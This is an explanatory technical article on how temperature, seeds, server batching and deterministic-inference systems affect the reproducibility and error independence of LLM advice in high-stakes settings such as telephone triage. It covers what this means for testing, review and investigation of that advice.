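# Deterministic or Randomly Sampled AI Advice in High-Stakes Decisions, and What Each Means for Oversight

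## What it means for AI advice to be deterministic or random

A large language model is a program that continues a text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, adds one piece, and repeats until the answer is complete. Whoever runs the model can set it to add the most probable piece every time, so that the same question should always get the same answer. They can also have it draw each piece at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case two people who ask the same question may get different advice. When the advice is about a medical emergency, a loan or a court case, this choice affects who gets hurt by a mistake and how easily anyone can find the mistake afterwards.

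Telephone triage makes a good test case. A nurse takes a call, writes a short note, and decides whether the caller needs an ambulance, an emergency department, an appointment or rest at home. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, gave 50 such notes to OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 ten times each and asked it to place each patient in one of five bands of urgency. For 28 notes the model chose the right band on all ten runs. For 12 it chose the wrong band on all ten. The remaining 10 moved between bands from run to run. ("Right" here means agreement with the authors of a commercial triage guideline, who wrote and checked the cases.)

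For the 10 notes on which the model's advice varied between runs, two callers with the same symptoms and the same note can get different advice, and nothing about either patient explains the difference. Without randomness, both callers get the same answer and an investigator can reproduce it later, but if that answer is wrong, it is wrong for every caller who fits the note. If the advice is random, the error misses some of those callers, and a supervisor who asks twice may notice that the answers disagree. This dilemma does not arise for the 12 notes that the model got wrong on every run. Those notes accounted for roughly 70% of its errors, which averaged about 17 per run.

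Errors of this kind can cause serious harm. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the tool advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed an emergency department. It missed a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. The researchers varied details such as the patient's race and the remarks of relatives, so these were not pure repetitions, but the overall rate still describes neither condition. The useful quantity is the case-level error rate, the probability that one sampled answer to a particular case is wrong.

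### From scores to a sentence

Language models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising each T = 1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

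Suppose only three continuations are possible, "emergency", "appointment" and "home", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, each probability is raised to the power of two, giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

| Temperature | "emergency" | "appointment" | "home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
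| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(One row doesn't add up to exactly one because of rounding.) Software can't divide by a temperature of zero, so at that setting it skips the random draw and picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. *Temperature*, a guide from the Canadian model company Cohere, says this always yields the same output, but Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical requests may still get different outputs.

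The advice from greedy decoding can differ from the advice a model gives most often under random sampling, because greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, and those tokens need not lead to the most probable conclusion. Suppose an answer can begin with "Go" (probability 0.4), "Book" (0.35) or "Arrange" (0.25), and that "Go" leads to the emergency department while the other two lead to an appointment. Greedy decoding always recommends the emergency department, even though random sampling would recommend an appointment 60% of the time.

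Top-p sampling falls between greedy decoding and a free draw. It draws only from the smallest set of top candidates whose combined probability passes a threshold p; the newsletter article *Temperature, Top-P, and Why Neither Knob Is the One You Want* uses 0.9 as its example. With the three triage options at T = 1, a threshold of 0.9 keeps all of them, since the first two reach only 0.8. A threshold of 0.75 removes "home" and rescales the others to 0.625 and 0.375. The cutoff removes unlikely answers whether they are right or wrong. The related top-k setting keeps a fixed number of candidates whatever their probabilities.

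Customers of the largest AI companies have been losing these controls. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* advised against temperatures below 1.0 because they could cause looping or worse performance on complex reasoning. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says that the service for that later model ignores any temperature or top-p value a customer sets, so a clinic that asks for a temperature of zero gets neither greedy decoding nor an error message. Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject non-default values, and its *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026 list the same settings as a possible cause of errors on Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which is possible on the smaller GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra. The suppliers of several commercial models have therefore already chosen between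 greedy and random decoding, but an organisation that runs a model on its own machines can still choose for itself.

### Seeds

Computers normally compute random numbers with a pseudo-random generator, which starts from a number called the seed and always produces the same sequence from the same seed. In the triage example, the program might assign "emergency" the range from 0 to 0.5, "appointment" the range from 0.5 to 0.8 and "home" the rest. If the generator produces 0.62, the next word is "appointment". If someone reruns the request with the same seed, the generator produces the same numbers in the same order, including 0.62 at this point. If the probabilities have not changed, the whole answer repeats.

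That condition has caused problems in practice. When OpenAI offered customers a seed setting, along with a fingerprint that changes when the company reconfigures its servers, it promised only a "best effort" at repeatable output. Microsoft says some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint both match. Cohere states that consecutive requests with the same seed produce the same tokens, but adds that model updates may change this. OpenAI may also be dropping the setting. The user who opened the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reported that the company had marked it as deprecated in its older programming interface and left it out of the newer one.

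### Three properties behind one word

A "deterministic" system can mean several things. The strictest meaning is exact reproducibility, where the same input, model and settings give an identical output, character for character. A reproducible output can still be wrong. Exact reproducibility also applies only to identical inputs, and two patients with the same illness rarely produce the same note. Even a moved comma can change the advice of a greedy system, which always picks the most probable next token. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite a finding that prompt formatting alone can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

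The terminology can be confusing. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* borrows its terms from the testing of measuring instruments. It uses "repeatability" for variation when the same prompt is used again for the same patient, and "reproducibility" for variation between nine differently worded prompts. Exact reproducibility, in the sense that the same input always gives the same output, does not remove the variation between prompts.

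Run-to-run consistency is a looser property: how often a system gives the same conclusion when the same request is repeated, even if the wording differs. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each question in a multiple-choice test of general knowledge ten times, and counted a question as consistent if at least nine answers agreed. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model, was consistent on 79% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 but only 50% at 1.0, while its average accuracy barely fell, from 64.5% to 61.6%. An overseer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the drop in consistency. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B was still consistent on 94% of questions at 1.0, so a system can choose every word by random sampling and still reach the same conclusion nearly every time. These models are older, and they answered with single letters. Long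 written advice may well be less stable, because one unlikely word can change the rest of the answer.

Greedy decoding brings consistency close to 100%, but not always to 100%. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of gender bias in emergency triage, ran 500 cases through Google's Gemini 3 Flash twice at a temperature of zero. Of the 499 pairs with usable answers, two differed, each by one urgency level.

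Consistent answers can still be wrong. Llama 3.3 70B gave consistent wrong answers to 16% of the questions at a temperature of 1.0 and to 18% at 0.3. GPT-5.2 made the same kind of error with the 12 patients it misjudged ten times out of ten.

The remaining property is independence of failures. Failures on a case are independent if one wrong answer makes the next answer to that case no more likely to be wrong than its case-level error rate already implies. Imagine a hundred callers who all produce the same note, and suppose that greedy decoding lands on whichever conclusion is more probable:

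| Case-level error rate | Callers wrongly advised, random draws | Callers wrongly advised, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 30 | 0 |
| 0.7 | about 70 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

Independent sampling helps some callers when the model is usually wrong about their case, harms some when it is usually right, and makes no difference when it is always wrong. In the middle row, it does prevent every caller from getting wrong advice. For some institutions, an unbroken run of errors may be far worse than the same number scattered over time.

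Seeds show that an operator can combine properties that look like opposites. Assume that the machinery repeats its arithmetic exactly:

| How the operator runs the model | Can an investigator replay an answer? | Do identical cases always get the same answer? | Can an error spare some identical cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Yes | Yes | No |
| One seed for all requests | Yes | Yes | No |
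| A new seed per request, stored | Yes | No | Yes |
| A new seed per request, discarded | No | No | Yes |

If an operator draws a new seed for each caller and stores it, answers vary across callers, but anyone with the record can, in principle, reproduce them. The need to replay answers is therefore not a reason to choose greedy decoding. Storing the seed doesn't ensure equal treatment, however, since two callers with the same note may still get different answers. If an engineer instead fixes a single seed for every request, perhaps to make debugging easier, the system still samples, but any error in one case is repeated in every identical case.

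### What an overseer does with an answer

People oversee AI advice by testing the system before use, reviewing each answer, and investigating when harm occurs. Each of these requires something different from the system.

Testers try a system on a set of cases before it is used on real ones. If the system uses greedy decoding, one run shows what it will do with that exact input, but not with a reworded one. If it samples randomly, one run shows only one of its possible outputs, and a case with an error rate of 0.1 will pass a single test nine times out of ten. Testers therefore seem to need run-to-run consistency so that behaviour in the test carries over to use, though a well-measured error rate might serve just as well. Consistency would then only reduce the number of runs they need.

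Reviewers such as doctors and loan officers usually see a single answer and must decide whether to trust it. Seeing the same answer repeated does little to help them, because a wrong answer can repeat too. They seem to need several answers that can fail independently, so that disagreement among them, or a vote over them, can serve as a warning. Reviewers would have had no such warning for the 12 patients on whom GPT-5.2 gave the same answer every time. An answer that reviewers can check step by step can also help. In Janiszewski and colleagues' system, the model answers the guideline's yes-or-no questions about the note and a fixed rule turns the answers into a recommendation, so a nurse can see which question decided the case. Three of the 50 notes still changed bands between runs, because the model's answers can vary even though the rule is deterministic, but none was wrong on all ten runs.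 The comparison favours this system because the test cases came from the guidelines it follows. On two outside sets of cases, its accuracy was only 0.41 and 0.58.

After AI advice harms a patient, an investigator wants to know what the system told the patient, what produced that answer, and how often the same case would go wrong again. A stored answer shows what the patient was told, and running the case many times with fresh random draws estimates how often the error occurs. Exact reproducibility lets the investigator confirm a disputed record and change one detail of the input at a time to see what produced the answer. But replay requires the original model, and Baltes and colleagues warn that commercial models change in ways their version names do not reveal. They describe a check of 18 published software studies that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five were complete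 enough to run, and none fully reproduced its original results. If researchers who meant their work to be repeated had this much trouble, a hospital may get more from complete records than from a promise of identical output.

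## Why identical requests get different answers, and what exact repetition costs

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet in the EQUITRIAGE study it occasionally gave identical cases different urgency levels. A common cause of such differences is rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme example:

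(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10^20 when the sum is rounded, so it is lost before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. A language model adds up thousands of products to compute its scores, and rounding differences arise there in the same way, though they are usually tiny.

### How other customers' requests change an answer

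Servers group requests from different customers into a batch and compute the next token for all of them together, because answering one request at a time would leave most of a server's processors idle. New requests join and finished ones leave between tokens, so the batch size keeps changing. For each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, the server runs a small program called a kernel, and the fastest way to divide a kernel's work depends on the batch size.

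Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, explain this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two processors. If the batch contains only one row, (a, b, c, d), the kernel splits it so that both processors have something to do: one computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and a final step adds the two results. If the batch contains four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds the numbers from left to right. Suppose the row is (10^20, 0, −10^20, 0.1). On its own, it gives

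(10^20 + 0) + (−10^20 + 0.1) = 10^20 − 10^20 = 0

and in a batch with three other rows it gives

((10^20 + 0) − 10^20) + 0.1 = 0.1

The numbers in the other rows make no difference. Their presence alone changes the result.

Most rounding differences have no visible effect because one token is clearly ahead of the rest, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *BLOCKLOCK* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traces one case to the 280th step of an answer, where a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 and two competing tokens swapped places. That was the smallest change possible at that score in bfloat16, the compact number format used in the tests. Greedy decoding turns such a change into a different word. Random sampling at a temperature of 1 is less sensitive, since a change of 0.125 in a token's score only multiplies its odds against any other token by e^0.125, or about 1.13. If the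 operator reuses a stored seed, the chosen word changes only when the random number falls very close to the boundary between two tokens' ranges.

One changed token then redirects the rest of the text, because the model computes each token from the text before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), first one at a time and then on a server that received six requests a second. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. In most pairs, almost no tokens matched after the first difference.

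Long answers are less likely to repeat exactly than short ones. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a 512-token answer would repeat exactly about 60% of the time, but a 10,000-token answer would do so less than once in 20,000 attempts. Reasoning models are closer to the second case because they write out long working before they answer.

Different wording often leads to the same conclusion. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two open-weight models under three levels of server load. They used greedy decoding and SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed with the load on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%). For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16 (1.2%). Each model's accuracy stayed within about a third of a percentage point. The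 same problem can change the actions of software agents. Qi and colleagues found that 2 of 188 requests to use a software tool produced a different command when the shape of the batch changed.

This leftover variation gives an overseer drawbacks of both approaches. It prevents exact replay, but it rarely changes an answer enough to reveal the model's uncertainty. It also makes a patient's advice depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment.

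### The September 2025 experiment

Horace He, a researcher at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, concluded in a post of 10 September 2025 on the company's research blog, *Connectionism*, that answers to identical requests vary mainly because the load on the server varies, and that servers without graphics chips (GPUs) have the same problem. Engineers had long blamed a race between processors. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and if the order of addition depended on which processor finished first, the total would vary from run to run. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports Horace He's observation that a model's calculations usually contain "not a single atomic add", the operation that would create such a race. The same multiplication, run twice on the same batch, gives exactly the same result.

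He and colleagues tested this by running one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero on vLLM, another open-source serving program, and got 80 different answers. They then replaced the kernels with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This property, called batch invariance, means that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it.

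A standard server behaves deterministically if the whole batch counts as the input. To reproduce one patient's answer, an investigator would therefore need to know the shape of the batch at every step, including the number and lengths of other customers' requests. Customers of a commercial service cannot see this information.

Identical requests can get different answers even when the batch size stays the same. Qi and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, with one request at a time, and still got different texts from the same prompt. The near-tie at the 280th step came from this test. They traced the variation to the default program for an operation called attention, and the variation disappeared when they switched that program off. Xin and colleagues identify another cause. Servers save work by storing their calculations for the beginning of a conversation, and using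 stored results instead of computing them again can change how the additions are grouped.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert can accept from one batch and drop the excess. Another customer's tokens could then fill an expert that a patient's request needed, which would change the calculation itself and not just its rounding. Batch-invariant kernels can't prevent this, because they only fix the order of addition. Other customers' requests can also affect the calculation when a server compresses numbers to eight bits using a scale computed across the whole batch. Mixture-of-experts models can still give repeatable answers if each token's route depends only on its own request, and Xin and colleagues achieved this with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

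Outsiders usually can't tell which of these causes is responsible in a commercial service. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models by Atil and colleagues, in which task scores differed by up to 70% between the best and worst of repeated runs on supposedly deterministic settings. The company may also have changed the service. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from three existing models, including Claude Opus 4.7, carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks it as AI-generated. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, requests with non-default sampling settings may not get the watermark, which suggests that it works by influencing the choice of tokens. If so, a request repeated after the change could get a different answer from a model with the same name. A provider could also make a similar change without announcing it.

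### Ways to make answers repeat

The simplest remedy is to stop batching. Gond and colleagues dismiss this because it severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle, which matters to a company with millions of users. That reduction might matter much less to a clinic that handles a few calls a minute on its own machine. The clinic would still have to test its set-up, since Qi and colleagues found variation even without batching.

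Batch-invariant kernels allow batching but always add numbers in the same order. They are slower because no single way of dividing the work suits every batch. With the four-number row, a kernel that always splits rows does unnecessary work when the batch has four rows, and one that never splits them leaves a processor idle when the batch has only one row. In a test by He and colleagues, a task that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with batch-invariant kernels. SGLang's developers then built a deterministic mode on these kernels, which LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. vLLM added a similar mode.

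Gond and colleagues measured how much SGLang's deterministic mode slows a busy server, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on H100s. At 12 requests a second, the median response time rose from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 requests a second, it rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds, and the slowest 1% of responses took more than 71 seconds. The mode also slows requests that don't need it. When only one of the 11 requests in a batch required exact repetition, the server's total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second.

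Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, keeps the fast kernels and checks their output. The server drafts a run of tokens with those kernels, then processes the run again in a fixed-size window so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the two versions agree, it releases the tokens. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first disagreement, replaces the next token with the checked version, discards the rest of the draft and continues from there. The server also replaces its stored intermediate results with the checked ones, because small differences could change later tokens.

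Only the requests that a customer marks as deterministic need this check. With 2% of requests marked, the median response time at 12 requests a second was 2.21 seconds, almost the same as on the standard server. This suits a company that runs occasional tests better than a hospital, which might have to mark every request because nobody knows in advance which case will lead to a complaint.

CoRun, the system by Zhao and colleagues, relies on a weaker property than batch invariance. Most fast kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests. This padding wastes little computation on a full server, but the waste becomes large as the server empties. When Qi and colleagues built their own version with 256 places and ran only four requests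 on an Nvidia A6000, it took 4.3 seconds, compared with 1.3 for ordinary batching.

BlockLock, from Qi and colleagues, uses a smaller fixed batch. It sorts prompts into classes by length and pads each one to the width of its class, so that a protected request always runs in a batch of the same shape. The padding adds little time when prompts in a class have similar lengths, but it added 43.5% for one group of requests whose lengths differed more. The guarantee applies to greedy decoding at a fixed batch size, and Qi and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models.

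Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, as Xin and colleagues observe in Detent, but serving programs switch between kernels, or change a kernel's settings, as the batch size changes. Two kernels can round the same sum differently. Detent analyses the code that makes these choices, finds the few values through which the batch influences them, and holds those values constant. It then searches for the permitted values that run fastest on the operator's usual traffic. Detent had to hold six values constant for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

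| System | Measured cost or gain | Models and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines kernels | 42 seconds instead of 26 for one task | Qwen3-8B in vLLM |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, tested by Gond and colleagues | 24–36% fewer tokens per second when processing stored requests | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, H100 |
| LLM-42 | 3% higher median response time with 2% of requests marked | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, H100 |
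| CoRun | 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3 |
| BlockLock | 5.4–6.9% more time than standard vLLM, whose batch-invariant mode more than doubled it | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, four requests at a time |
| Detent | 1.04–1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s |

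These figures can't be ranked against each other, because the teams used different models, loads and measures. The highest figures for the older deterministic modes also come partly from tests where requests arrived faster than the system could answer them, so the queue kept growing. In two comparisons where Xin and colleagues gave each system a load it could sustain, the older modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

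Xin and colleagues also compared Detent with LLM-42 on one H100, using Llama-3.1-8B. Detent protected every request throughout. LLM-42's median response time was 15–20% longer than Detent's when LLM-42 protected 2% of requests, and about four to five times as long when it protected all of them. For this test, the team had to adapt LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang. Their version came within 1.1% of the original's response times, but it failed a prespecified check on stored requests, and they replaced the check after seeing the data. They explain, plausibly, that the check compared each version with a baseline that had since become much faster, but an independent test would be more convincing.

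Detent's speed also depends on steady traffic. When Xin and colleagues tuned it for short chats and then sent it long documents, responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B took up to 4.17 times as long as with the right tuning. Detent doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. On the mathematics problems, they found no significant difference between Detent and SGLang's deterministic mode, and standard SGLang scored about the same as both.

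The evidence for all these systems comes from tests on particular machines, apart from some mathematical arguments about their design. Vosti, a 2026 system by Qin and colleagues, adds formal verification, a proof that the software meets a precise specification. According to Xin and colleagues, it covers a serving program that runs on a single GPU, so it excludes models that need several.

### What a seed can and can't repeat

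An operator who wants varied answers that can still be replayed needs more than batch-invariant arithmetic. The random numbers have to repeat as well, and they may not if the server assigns them by position in the batch, since a request can move to another position halfway through an answer. CoRun attaches the random number generator to the request. SGLang uses a method that computes each random number directly from the seed. For each token i, it adds random noise to the score and picks the token with the highest total:

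chosen token = the i with the largest value of z_i / T + g_i, where g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

Here z_i is the token's score, T is the temperature and u_i is a random number between 0 and 1. With noise of this form, called Gumbel noise, each token has the highest total with exactly its softmax probability. The method is as random as an ordinary draw, but anyone with the seed and the same scores can repeat it.

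Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode did not always reproduce seeded answers. The answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p, and stayed the same only when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling. A hospital that tested the mode with the same settings for every request would have missed this.

Detent avoided the problem by allowing no other kind of sampling. Xin and colleagues used it to generate 512 answers at a temperature of 1 from each of three models, the largest being Llama-3.1-70B on four H100s. Every answer repeated bit for bit when they changed the batch, though throughput was 8–16% lower than on a standard server. It is therefore technically possible, on machines that the operator controls, to give each caller a fresh draw that an investigator can still replay, with a moderate loss of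 throughput.

### What customers of AI companies can set

Customers of commercial services have few of these options. Anthropic began refusing non-default temperature, top-p and top-k values with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer complained that the change took effect on the day of release and asked what could replace a temperature of zero for "deterministic-ish output". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers of these newest models to omit all three settings, though Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. Customers cannot set a seed instead, since Anthropic's *Class* reference page for Ruby programmers lists no seed among the settings of a request.

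According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference, support for settings can differ by model, "particularly for newer reasoning models". In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer who set the temperature of one such model to 0.1 posted the resulting error, which said that the model accepted only the default of 1. The developer had been using the older GPT-4o mini and had been advised to replace it with GPT-5 nano. An organisation that followed that advice would have moved from nearly greedy decoding to a full random draw.

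Google's older models offer more control over sampling. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets a temperature of zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Code copied from it would still run on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but that model ignores the setting, so the answers would be randomly sampled.

Intermediaries can hide a restriction in the same way. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models. Anthropic's own service rejects a temperature of zero for Claude Opus 4.7, but according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, OpenRouter ignores the setting, so the customer gets an answer and no warning. An error message is much better for oversight, because without one a hospital could record "temperature 0" beside thousands of decisions that were in fact randomly sampled.

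A customer can check for this by sending one open-ended request many times. If the service uses greedy decoding, most answers should match for a long stretch before diverging, as in Gond and colleagues' experiment. If it samples at random, the answers will usually diverge within the first sentence or two. This test can show that a setting doesn't work, but not prove that it does.

Anthropic's newest models also limit what an investigator can do with a stored conversation. A customer's records may include the model's reasoning from earlier turns, which the customer returns with each new message. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts this reasoning only from the account that produced it or a linked account. If an outside investigator sends it from an unlinked account, Anthropic's servers remove it and the request still succeeds, so the replay starts from less information than the original. If an investigator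 changes an earlier message, perhaps to see whether a patient's age affected the advice, and returns the reasoning that followed it, the request fails by default. The investigator can have the servers drop the affected reasoning instead, but then the replay differs from the original in both the edited message and the missing reasoning.

### What an operator must keep fixed

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can choose the temperature, store a seed for each request and turn on a deterministic mode. Xin and colleagues express what the output then depends on as a formula:

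y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

The output y depends on the prompt x, the seed s, the model and its code M, the deployment D (such as the serving program and the type and number of GPUs), the tuned settings T (not the temperature), and the state of the batch B. A batch-invariant system removes only the dependence on B, so the operator still has to record the other five and be able to restore them.

If the conditions are met, someone outside the organisation can rerun a request and check that the output matches bit for bit, which would expose an altered record or an answer from a different model. But routine maintenance can break the conditions. When Xin and colleagues tuned Detent separately for light and heavy loads, the two versions could produce different texts because they added numbers in different orders. Switching to new GPUs or spreading the model over a different number of them can have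 the same effect. To reproduce last year's advice exactly, a hospital would need last year's software and settings, and the same type of GPUs.

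## Statistical theory: when random sampling makes errors independent

The usual reason for a hospital to sample AI advice at random is that independent draws keep one mistake from reaching every patient. Whether they do depends on how the model's errors are distributed across cases.

Let p(x) be the case-level error rate for case x. The model generates each answer to a case separately, using new random numbers, so errors on that case are independent. If p(x) is 0.4 for a triage note, two answers are both wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Statisticians call this conditional independence because it holds for a given case.

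Conditional independence requires each answer to be sampled with its own random numbers. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) warns that independence can fail if a server reuses hidden state between requests, if one answer feeds into the next, or if the random number streams are linked. If a service stores its answer to a common question and gives the same text to the next customer, it has made only one draw.

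Across a mixed stream of cases, the independence disappears. If the model gets an unknown case wrong, that case is probably a hard one, so a second answer to it is more likely than usual to be wrong too. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for programs that several teams write independently and that then vote on each output, a design meant for uses such as flight control. They compared it to tossing two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If chance picks the condition, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent overall only if every input is equally hard. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, restate the result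 as

P(both wrong) = μ² + Var(p)

where μ is the average error rate and Var(p) is the variance of p(x) across cases. For a language model, repeated samples take the place of the teams' programs.

A small variance can matter a great deal when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, a program fails on one input in 5,000 on average, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the voting system's failure rate below one in a billion, but the system actually needs 17.

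### A thousand triage cases

Suppose a model must decide whether each of 1,000 callers needs an emergency department, with only two possible answers. The probability of a wrong answer, p(x), is 0.05 for 800 callers, 0.4 for 150, and 0.8 for the remaining 50. If the model samples one answer per caller, the expected number of errors is 40 + 60 + 40 = 140, an average rate of 0.14.

If each answer scores 1 when wrong and 0 when right, the variance of the score has two parts:

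μ(1 − μ) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

0.1204 = 0.0384 + 0.0820

Here E means the average over cases. Var(p) comes from differences between cases, and E[p(1 − p)] from the randomness that remains within each case. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share that comes from differences between cases:

ρ = Var(p) / [μ(1 − μ)] ≈ 0.32

ρ ranges from 0, where all cases are equally hard and repeated answers fail independently, to 1, where the model is always right or always wrong about each case and asking again doesn't change which. In the example, after one wrong answer, the model's second answer to the same caller is wrong 41% of the time, compared with 14% for a caller picked at random.

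Running one case n times tells a tester as much about the average error rate as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] answers to different cases, where ρ is the correlation between errors on repeated runs of the same case. With ρ = 0.32, ten runs of one case give as much information as about 2.6 answers to different cases, and no number of runs gives more than 1/ρ, or about 3.1, answers' worth.

Real models often concentrate their errors more than this. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models, ten times per item, whether a response agreed with a reference answer. On a set where about half the responses agreed, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*,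 ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and found a median intraclass correlation of 0.744. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. They used a temperature of 0.3, which makes repeated answers to the same problem vary less than a temperature of 1 would. How much of the variance comes from repetition also depends on the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models graded the quality of responses to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in their scores came from repeated grading of the same question.

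Sampling again from the same model can't make its hard cases easier. Popov and Littlewood explain that programs written by different methods can do better, because inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another. Joint failures can then be even rarer than under independence. A second model could help a triage service in the same way, but only if different callers are hard for it.

### What a vote can do

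Self-consistency samples several answers and takes the most common. With two possible answers and an odd number of samples n, the vote is wrong when more than half of the samples are wrong:

P(vote wrong) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n answers are wrong. For p = 0.4 and n = 5, the terms for three, four and five wrong answers are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, so the vote is wrong 31.7% of the time.

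| Cases | p(x) | Expected errors, one answer | Expected errors, vote of five | Expected errors, likelier answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.05 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.4 | 60 | 48 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 47 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 0.14 on average | 140 | 96 | 50 |

The vote nearly eliminates errors on the easy cases, slightly reduces them on the cases of medium difficulty, and increases them on the hard cases. A vote of 101 samples would reduce total errors to about 53, but it would get nearly all 50 hard cases wrong.

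*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows this effect in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that judged coding work against a checklist. On the 19.8% of checklist items that the model usually misjudged, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven and zero with nine. The zero is guaranteed because the same nine answers were used both to identify these items and as the votes, but the formula predicts the earlier fall.

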